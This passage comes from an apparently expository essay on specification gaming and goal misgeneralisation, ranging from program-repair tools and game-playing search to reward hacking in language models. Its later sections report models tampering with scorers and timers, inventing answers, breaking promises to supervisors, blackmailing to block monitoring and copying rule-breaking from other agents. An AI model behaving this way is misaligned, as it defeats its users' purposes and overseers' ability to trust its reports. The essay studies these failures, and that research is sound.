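For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported repairs gave the right output even on the tests. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program ended without signalling an error, so a program with the wrong output could pass. For the other 18, GenProg produced 110 repairs that gave the right output on the tests, and 104 of these amounted to deleting a single piece of functionality. Some repairs introduced new security holes.

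Qi and colleagues then built a much simpler system called Kali, which can delete a line or block of code, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. Kali found repairs that passed the tests for 27 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18, and Kali's repairs were correct for three bugs. Finding the gaps in the tests therefore did not require GenProg's evolutionary method.

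They also reran GenProg on the bugs it had repaired wrongly, after adding tests that exposed each bad repair, and it produced no repairs. They suggest that the correct repair may not be among the changes GenProg can make, or that its search may be too inefficient to find it. Most of the programs failed only one test at the start, so a partly repaired copy scored no better than the original.

This result is stronger evidence than Weimer's story about the sixth test, because it covers many bugs and the researchers published their test cases. However, by their own count, 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes in what the program did, so there was nothing to fix. Two of the researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had also built competing repair systems.

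GenProg's creators accept part of the criticism. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write that tests are always a partial specification, so it is always possible to write a program that passes them but misses the full purpose. They also think that requiring a repair to match the developer's own fix is probably too strict. For example, one GenProg repair to OpenLDAP, a directory server, removed a faulty loop and so limited certain tags to values up to 127. OpenLDAP defines only 30 of these tags, so in practice the program behaves exactly as it would with the developer's fix.

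In another of their examples, a repair closed a security hole in a web server but disabled one kind of text replacement. They replayed past traffic, including 12,000 requests to the affected software, and the share of those requests with a changed response was not statistically different from zero. If attackers are exploiting a hole while nobody is on duty, the owner may well prefer losing the feature to leaving the hole open. Whether such a repair is specification gaming or a sensible precaution could therefore depend on the owner.

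### The Tetris pause

A program playing Tetris paused the game forever. Most of its objective came from recorded play, and nobody told it not to lose, although a popular story says someone did.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) explains how software plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console with 2,048 bytes of general memory. Tom Murphy, a computer scientist, presented the work at a joke conference on 1 April 2013, although he insists that it is "100% real". He first recorded himself briefly playing a game. One program then searched the recording for memory locations whose values went up as he played.

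It combined these locations into ordered lists that work like dates, where the month matters only if the years are the same. In Super Mario Bros., the program can compare the world number first and then the level within that world. It weighted each list by how far its value had risen between the start and end of the recording, and the weighted lists became the objective.

A second program then searched for button presses that raised these values. These button presses also came from the recording, which was cut into pieces of ten video frames, or about a sixth of a second. The program tried possible continuations of the game on a simulated console, committed to the best ten frames, and repeated.

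Murphy wrote the search settings and the assumption that winning means numbers go up. The particular numbers and the moves came from the recording. His assumption caused trouble in *The Karate Kid*, where a player wins by making the opponent's health go down.

The program played Tetris very badly and never completed a line. Placing a piece earns a few points, so it probably gained by dropping pieces quickly wherever they fell. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

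The objective contained nothing about losing. Murphy explains a similar pause in *Bubble Bobble* this way: some memory values, such as the position in the music, keep rising while the game is paused, so pausing probably counts as modest progress. The same explanation probably applies to Tetris, since the objective there seems to have included counters that rise with every frame. The program could pause only because Murphy had recorded himself getting through the menus with the start button, which also pauses the game. If he had started recording after the menus, the program would presumably have lost.

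In *Bubble Bobble*, the pause was useful. The program stayed paused for about a thousand frames while it tried different continuations, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. The search produced this pause in the same way as the other one, although a spectator would call this one clever and the other a cheat.

Murphy published his code and reported all seven games he had tried, using settings he had tuned on Super Mario Bros., so he didn't single out Tetris for being funny. But the pause, though well documented, is an anecdote, because he describes only one Tetris session. He also didn't test his explanation by removing the counters from the objective and running the program again.

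### The rule that took the credit

Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko to discover new ideas. He gave it a stock of concepts and rules of thumb, which it altered and combined into new ones. It could also apply its rules to other rules. Each item had a slot for the name of its creator and a number for its worth, up to about 1,000, which Eurisko could adjust. When it was designing fleets for a war game called Traveller, it first rated energy guns at 500, then lowered the rating to 100 after simulated battles showed that armour could easily stop them.

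Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that during one run Lenat noticed a new rule whose worth kept rising. The rule found the new concepts with the highest worth and put its own name in their creator slots, but did nothing useful. Lenat had written the system for assigning credit, and Eurisko's search through possible rules found one that exploited it, because any rule could edit the record of who had discovered what.

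Lenat described the repair in his 1983 paper on Eurisko. The rules could change Eurisko's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he added, and he moved a small part of the code to where the rules could not modify it.

The evidence for this episode comes only from Lenat's observation of his own program. He left Eurisko running overnight and came back each morning to encourage promising ideas and weed out mistakes, so it is hard to know what it would have done without him. When its fleet won a national Traveller tournament in 1981, he claimed about 60 per cent of the credit. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called Eurisko's forerunner AM a methodological failure because nobody had studied afterwards why it succeeded and failed. The same criticism applies to the credit-taking rule, since there seems to be no record of how often such rules appeared.

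### Creatures that fell over

Researchers in digital evolution run evolutionary algorithms, of which GenProg's is one. The selection usually depends on a score that the researcher wrote, called a fitness function. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories from people who had worked with such programs, including these:

| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
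| Creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
| Creatures that jump | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Some tall towers that stood still |
| Creatures that jump, second attempt | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Heavy heads on long poles, which toppled and swung the foot of the pole into the air |
| Software that brakes a landing aircraft gently | Simulated stress on the aircraft and pilot | Forces so large that the computer sometimes recorded them as zero |
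| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Energy in a physics model | All the atoms at the same point |

The falling creatures disappeared from Karl Sims's early-1990s experiment after he let each creature settle before measuring its speed. The jumping experiment shows that a corrected score can have a new loophole. The physicists in the carbon project corrected their model once, got another result that violated the laws of physics, and ended the collaboration.

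Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms at Michigan State University, needed three attempts to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He wanted to prevent this so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, his program measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady at first, then started to rise again.

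Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each family line and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

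Some mutants happened to go still during the test, without any planning, so the program kept them and their descendants inherited the behaviour.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection, so, like Krakovna's list, it doesn't show how often scores go wrong. Still, they think a mismatch between the score and the intention is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. The researchers who ran the experiments supplied the stories, and in several of them, changing the score or the test changed what evolved. That makes the stories somewhat better evidence than a single odd result, although few had a proper comparison group.

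The collection also includes surprises that the researchers welcomed. One team searched for a way for a six-legged robot to walk without its feet touching the ground, and expected to find none. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

### Did these programs learn?

Several of the people who built these programs thought the programs did learn. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, call AM an experiment in "learning by discovery". Eurisko changed its ratings after thousands of simulated battles. Murphy calls it learning when his program extracts the objective from his recording. Program-repair researchers say that a repair is "overfitting" if it passes the tests but misses their purpose, borrowing the machine learning term for a model that matches its training data too closely.

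Some of the evolved systems are learned models by any ordinary definition. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to train a neural network to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The network exploited a previously unknown bug to raise the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Evolution was the training method, so this case provides little evidence about search without learning.

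In another experiment, researchers wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Because the researchers presented food and poison in strict alternation, evolution produced networks that scored well without learning this. These networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating.

The maze controller and Kali are the clearest cases without learning, since neither adjusted itself to data or reward. The synthesis algorithm computed the controller's strategy from the rules of the maze, without running any trials, and the resulting robot parked in its neighbour's corner. Kali tried simple edits and accepted those that passed the tests, including many that did not fix the bug.

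## Experiments with learned models

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the program's reward was its score. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to do this, but the same is true of the program that paused Tetris, so the example adds little to the evidence from programs that only search.

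Most recent experiments use language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing before their developers train them with rewards. These models can read a task's instructions and often describe what the author wanted, which no flight computer or benefits program could do.

### A summary of a missing article

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to complete several small tasks and save its answers. One task is to summarise an article, but the file for that task is empty. The checking script tests only whether every task has an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script, then made up a summary of the missing article. In other settings, a sales assistant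 can reach its quota by logging a colleague's sale as its own, and an email assistant can hide a message suggesting that the user replace the assistant.

Every leading model tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. These models all came out in 2025, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

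Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models to find out what drives the behaviour. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by reasoning training, in which a model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded for correct answers to problems such as maths and coding. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. A rise of 170 per cent would take a model from gaming 10 per cent of its tasks to 27 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

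Part of that rise comes from greater skill, since some models without reasoning training got stuck in the more complicated settings before they could exploit anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't determine whether the training had rewarded similar exploits or had only encouraged a style of reasoning that leads to them.

Letting a trained model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

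Instructions helped a good deal. When the prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers in the missing-article setting fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, for which it fell to 7 per cent. Forbidding the specific exploit nearly eliminated it in the sales setting but made less difference in coding. The sprinkler's owner couldn't have fixed her controller by giving it instructions in English. With rule-based programs and learned models alike, though, somebody has to think of an exploit before forbidding it.

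Some of the measurements may overstate gaming. A customer-service model counts as gaming if it withholds its rating link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones. Any difference in the other direction counts as zero, so chance alone will produce a small gaming score. In a multiple-choice test, the model is told that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer. A model that picks that answer may be treating the prompt as an instruction rather than gaming the grader.

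### The boat race in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of small grid puzzles from 2017 into text, including a version of the boat race. Several of the puzzles have one score that the agent receives and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. In the boat puzzle, the agent earns reward by crossing arrow squares in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. The models had no training on the puzzles, and the prompt described neither the goal nor the rewards.

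GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back off, even after describing this movement in its written reasoning. Çağatan and Zhao present this as gaming without any training for the task, but bad play would explain it equally well. GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, received 24.07, so the loop was not much of an exploit.

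The same doubt applies to a puzzle with a supervisor who is sometimes absent. The models took a forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not taking advantage of the absence. Good behaviour could be accidental too. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on a puzzle about accepting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect and walked into it.

Part of the problem was that the task was ambiguous. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. That was still less than half the score Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without that instruction.

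Their training experiments are more convincing. They took four smaller models that initially scored close to the minimum on the puzzles and trained them on the visible reward alone. In the boat puzzle, the two largest reached a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50. The models found the back-and-forth trick almost at once, and training reinforced it before any attempt completed a lap. Adding a bonus for more varied output didn't stop them from using it.

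### Did o3 know?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do by themselves, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a piece of code run faster. The scoring program compared the code's output with a correct answer and timed it. o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it instead of calculating it. The code also disabled a step the timer relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. When METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025).

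o3 correctly described the user's intention and also behaved in a way that defeated it. The rule-based programs in this record had no comparable ability to describe what people wanted. MCAS, for example, had no representation of what Boeing wanted, so people could learn that only from Boeing's engineers or their documents.

o3's "no" is limited evidence, because o3 gave it afterwards, in reply to a question that may have suggested something was wrong. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. The reasoning o3 wrote before acting is better evidence. OpenAI ran METR's automatic detector over 2,752 of METR's past queries and shared the 15 most suspicious cases. In these, METR found that o3 reasoned about the exploit in much the same terms as in its final output.

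METR detected specification gaming in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. It was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks overall as on the software tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

On one research task, METR added a line telling o3 either to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat. This made almost no difference, and o3 still exploited the scoring in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt described the work as helping scientists, with real consequences. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which adapted one of METR's tasks and three other scenarios, also found that o3 exploited the scenarios far more than four other models did, often after an instruction not to. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found instructions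 more effective, possibly because theirs named the exploit. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is rough.

People who tried METR's tasks received money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who used an exploit of this kind. But they had easier options, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally took them.

### Following the grader

A model that aims to satisfy its users and a model that aims to satisfy whatever scores its work will behave identically as long as the scoring is right. A team from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI devised a way to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards a certain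 coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. If R is the share of programs written in that style, then the measure is:

R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference rather than the other party's. The documents have to state both preferences because, in early trials, models given only one party's preference tended to respond as if others shared it.

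Højmark and colleagues first tried the measure on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It usually identified the party each model was trained to please, though it did less well on the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of o3, without safety training. The grader's influence grew over the run, while the relative influence of the other parties changed much less.

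Another experiment tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the work without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
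|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. The documents' main effect was therefore to make it honest when it learned from them that the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues say they chose because it was striking, the late version recalls that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, works out that the grader would fail an honest answer, and makes the promise intending to break it.

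The A320's braking logic would have kept the spoilers down at Warsaw regardless of who was assessing it. A rule can depend on who is watching only if someone writes that condition into it, and nobody wrote such a condition for o3.

The evidence for a rise over training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The measure also can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Some support comes from models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tests until they learned to tamper with the tests. The average pull of the grader was 86 percentage points for one based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 for one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2.

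### From exploits to other misbehaviour

A fault in a hand-written rule does not spread to the program's other behaviour. By contrast, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learned models can change more broadly. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit faulty coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

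Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by, for example, ending the program before any test ran. They then placed it in unrelated situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, as a trading assistant, it could increase its own influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. The models that had learned to exploit the tests misbehaved more, on average, than those that hadn't.

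Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was "considered aligned behavior in this case" prevented most of this. The model exploited the tests just as thoroughly, but its misbehaviour elsewhere stayed close to that of models that never learned to hack. So the exploit itself may matter less than what the model learns about it from context. However, another group that tried to reproduce Anthropic's results found no measurable benefit from this remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting.

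Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same protection in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to exploit the tests, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's statements about an exploit therefore seem to be a poor guide to how the exploit will affect it. The result is also a reason for some caution about Højmark and colleagues' measure, which uses the same technique for implanting beliefs, though they observed behaviour directly and did no further reward training.

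### From one agent to another

The two guidance units on Ariane 501 failed together because they ran the same program on the same input, but copies of a language model can behave quite differently depending on the text in each copy's context. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with just over 20,000 agents, most of which ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

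Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone broke the rule. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' submissions. When it contained a rule-breaking solution labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents that saw it broke the rule too, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work.

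Rejecting rule-breaking solutions gave limited protection. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 such solutions, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still broke the rule. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one rule-breaking neighbour, 44 per cent broke the rule, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall rate of rule-breaking after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent.

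The spread had clear limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted violation. Agents that had seen an accepted violation were more likely to break the rule again on a second problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

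Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label as permission, or that the record may simply give them a method that passes when every honest attempt fails. Both probably contribute. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied.

### Exploits by invitation

A third of Vaid's team agents broke the rule in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among single agents that received this sentence, 30 of 68 broke the rule. Among team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, only 4 of 68 did. A sceptic can fairly say that many agents took the sentence literally as the definition of success, despite the rule against doing so.

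Jose and Stastny went further and hinted at the available exploits in their prompts, as Anthropic had. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the open-model research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and trained Qwen 3 models on them with reinforcement learning. The models learned to use the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless EleutherAI prompted them to look for loopholes.

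EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about a quarter of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent. Whether reward training on a faulty score produces gaming therefore depends on the model, and perhaps on how long the training lasts, since commercial developers can afford far more of it than EleutherAI could.

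The tasks are also artificial, since a programmer who had to pass a test that every correct program fails would normally complain. Any pass reveals an exploit, so the tasks are useful for finding exploits, but they can't be used to measure how often models game ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. METR's figure of 0.7 per cent is a better guide because it comes from tasks that people can solve, although METR thinks it may have missed a good many cases.

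Words such as "cheating" also cause difficulty because they suggest a motive. Vaid counts code as cheating if, for instance, it names particular test inputs, which describes what the agent did but not why. METR put quotation marks around the word at first and acknowledged that the category's boundaries are unclear. On a task involving programming contests, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but no such answers existed. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but said it was unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating. It also suggested that models may treat some tests as games in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

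The models METR tested also received no reward for their scores during these tests. If they were pursuing reward, they were doing so out of habits from earlier training. Højmark and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by testing only whether changing what a model believes about the grader changes its behaviour, which requires no assumption about whether the model feels it is getting away with something.

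### The coin at the end of the level

A learned model can also go wrong when its objective is correct. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

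In goal misgeneralisation, a learned model competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training objective was correct. A program written to go to the coin would do so wherever the coin was, but the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues rewarded for reaching the coin learned to go right instead. The agent therefore earns a low score in the new levels, whereas in specification gaming the unwanted behaviour earns a high score, as it did for the boat in the lagoon.

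Researchers checked what the agent had learned by making the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, so it was heading to the right rather than towards the wall. In another game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the agent was later given plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

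More varied training helps. The agent went for the coin far more often when the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them elsewhere.

Success rates alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin on the right still collected it in 59.13 per cent of test levels, only slightly above the baseline of 55.50 per cent. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way.

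Later experiments have found the same failure in other settings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports it in grid mazes, even when training used randomly varied levels. If few levels require different behaviour for the intended goal and the wrong one, an agent loses little reward on average by pursuing the wrong goal. The paper also tests favouring training levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less reward than it could have. This made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, but not in every case.

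Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most agents trained on one object and then on a second. Brown and Young then tested them on 276 pairings of objects, including colours and shapes absent from training. Nothing in the training determined which object an agent should prefer, but the preferences were orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairings they had set aside. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

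The paper describes its setting as a toy one, and the details don't carry over neatly to other settings. Its agents usually followed shape more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. The reward doesn't determine whether an agent will learn to follow shape or colour.

Language models can fail in this way too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice maths questions in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate. They then tested the models on questions with the correct answer in random positions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, about the same as guessing. The same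 model got 67 per cent right when trained with shuffled answers. Some larger models were little affected by the biased training.

The habit of choosing option A extended well beyond maths. On one question that offered a harmful action and honest work, the small model chose the harmful action in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Further training on shuffled questions removed the habit in some models but left others with a strong preference for A.

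Several models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but then picked A. In one case the reasoning explicitly rejected A. MYCIN's developers could trace a diagnosis back through the rules that had produced it, but here the written steps led to one answer and the model gave another. The measured frequency of this mismatch depended on the method. For Qwen2.5-3B, a check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning found it in 19 per cent of answers, while the figure was 66 per cent when another language model acted as judge.

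## Are they the same failure? The arguments

The CoinRun agent ran past its coin for much the same reason that the sprinkler iced the pavement. Going right had worked in every training level, and watering dry soil had been harmless all summer, but then the situation changed. The boat in the lagoon went wrong without any such change. It tried many ways of scoring points during training, which reinforced the one that scored best.

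People who see a single kind of failure emphasize that in all three cases, the program satisfied its instructions but not their purpose. Others see two kinds because the programs came to do this in different ways.

### The conditions nobody writes down

The argument that the two are the same failure is older than specification gaming. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrated the qualification problem with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible. You could add conditions until the rule was almost impossible to use, and somebody would still think of another.

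In the section *Missionaries and Cannibals*, he imagines giving someone a well-known puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. The man trying to solve it suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but nothing in it excludes one. Once you rule out bridges, the man suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the answer, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

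The bridge and the helicopter resemble the robot arm's flipped block because they satisfy the wording in a way the puzzle's author didn't want. The leak and the sea monster resemble the frost because they make the intended plan fail. McCarthy gave the same explanation for all of them, that no statement of a problem can list everything absent from it.

Under his proposed remedy, circumscription, the program assumes that the only things that can prevent a crossing are those that follow from the facts it has. If someone later adds a leak to those facts, the program withdraws its conclusion that the crossing is possible. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Programmers could also add exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, without rewriting the original rule. Researchers were still working on the formal details two decades later, when Kartha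 (2001) proposed a simpler version in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*.

Circumscription would have made the sprinkler's rule easier to fix, but it wouldn't have saved the postman. The rule would be to water dry soil unless something is wrong with watering, and the homeowner could add frost to the list of possible problems. Until she did, the controller would conclude that nothing was wrong and open the valve. McCarthy acknowledged that such a conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

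### Peas, vases and contracts

Lawyers and economists have a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side means it to require payment for rotten peas, or delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

Several of the reasons given for incomplete contracts fit rule-based programs well. People fail to think of a circumstance, as the homeowner did with frost. They decide that a term would take too much work to draft, which is roughly why she set one threshold for the whole garden, and the lavender rotted as a result. Or they can't express the term in an enforceable form, as happened to the designers of the reactive synthesis maze, whose formulas could not express a ban on blocking the other robot.

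Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison with contracts to language models. A complete contract for a language model would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

Their main example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it, because she would expect to pay for breakages, lose her job or feel ashamed. A court would also treat avoiding such damage as an implied term of her contract, just as McCarthy's judge found an implied term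 for the customer whose bird cage had no top.

This robot is a learned model, but it fails in the same way as the sprinkler. It did not search for a vase to break. The example therefore supports the view that the two failures are the same, at least for some learned models.

Other results from the economics of contracts don't carry over to fixed rules. Economists mostly study agents who respond to incentives, and Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build on that work. They suppose that a task has several aspects of quality, that the evaluation measures only some of them, and that the agent has limited effort to divide. An aspect with true importance *w* and reward *r* then carries this weight in the agent's behaviour:

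- measured aspects: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*
- unmeasured aspects: (1 − λ)*w*

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of what its designers want. Wang and Huang prove that the agent will put too little effort into what nobody measures.

Suppose a model's answers need to be both polite and accurate, the two matter equally, and the evaluation measures only politeness. If *w* and *r* are 1 and λ is 0.5, politeness has a weight of 1 and accuracy 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the model spends 80 per cent of its effort on politeness and 20 per cent on accuracy, although an even split would be best. Total quality is about 5 per cent lower than it could be, so the distortion can be small even though it is unavoidable under these assumptions.

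The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour responds to how people evaluate it. How hard MCAS pushed the nose down did not depend on whether anyone was measuring it. Every specification may have gaps, but the theorem only describes what happens when a system optimises against a specification.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose one option in 1,000 satisfies the wording of an instruction but defeats its purpose. A fixed rule applied to one random case has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing this way. A search that tries 5,000 options has about a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one such option (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), and it selects that option if it scores highest.

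This calculation assumes that the options are independent, so that finding one harmless doesn't change the odds for the next. Real searches often try many variations on the same idea. If the 5,000 options are really 50 ideas with 100 near-identical versions of each, the chance of finding a bad one falls to about 4.9 per cent. A search that follows rising scores towards a loophole could be much more likely to find one than random sampling.

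A fixed rule can also cause harm through repeated use. If a sprinkler has an independent 0.1 per cent risk of doing harm each morning, it has the same 99.3 per cent chance of doing harm at least once over 5,000 mornings, or nearly 14 years. NATS's program processed more than 15 million flight plans before one stopped it.

The important difference therefore arises after the program first hits the gap. The sprinkler should have about five bad mornings in 5,000, and one bad morning doesn't make another more likely. But a search that finds a high-scoring loophole keeps it, so an option that was one in 1,000 becomes the program's normal behaviour.

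Selecting by an imperfect measure can mislead even when the measure has no obvious loophole. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height may be a fair guide to ability on average, but the candidates who score highest on any imperfect measure will tend to disappoint, because some of them score high partly through error in the measure.

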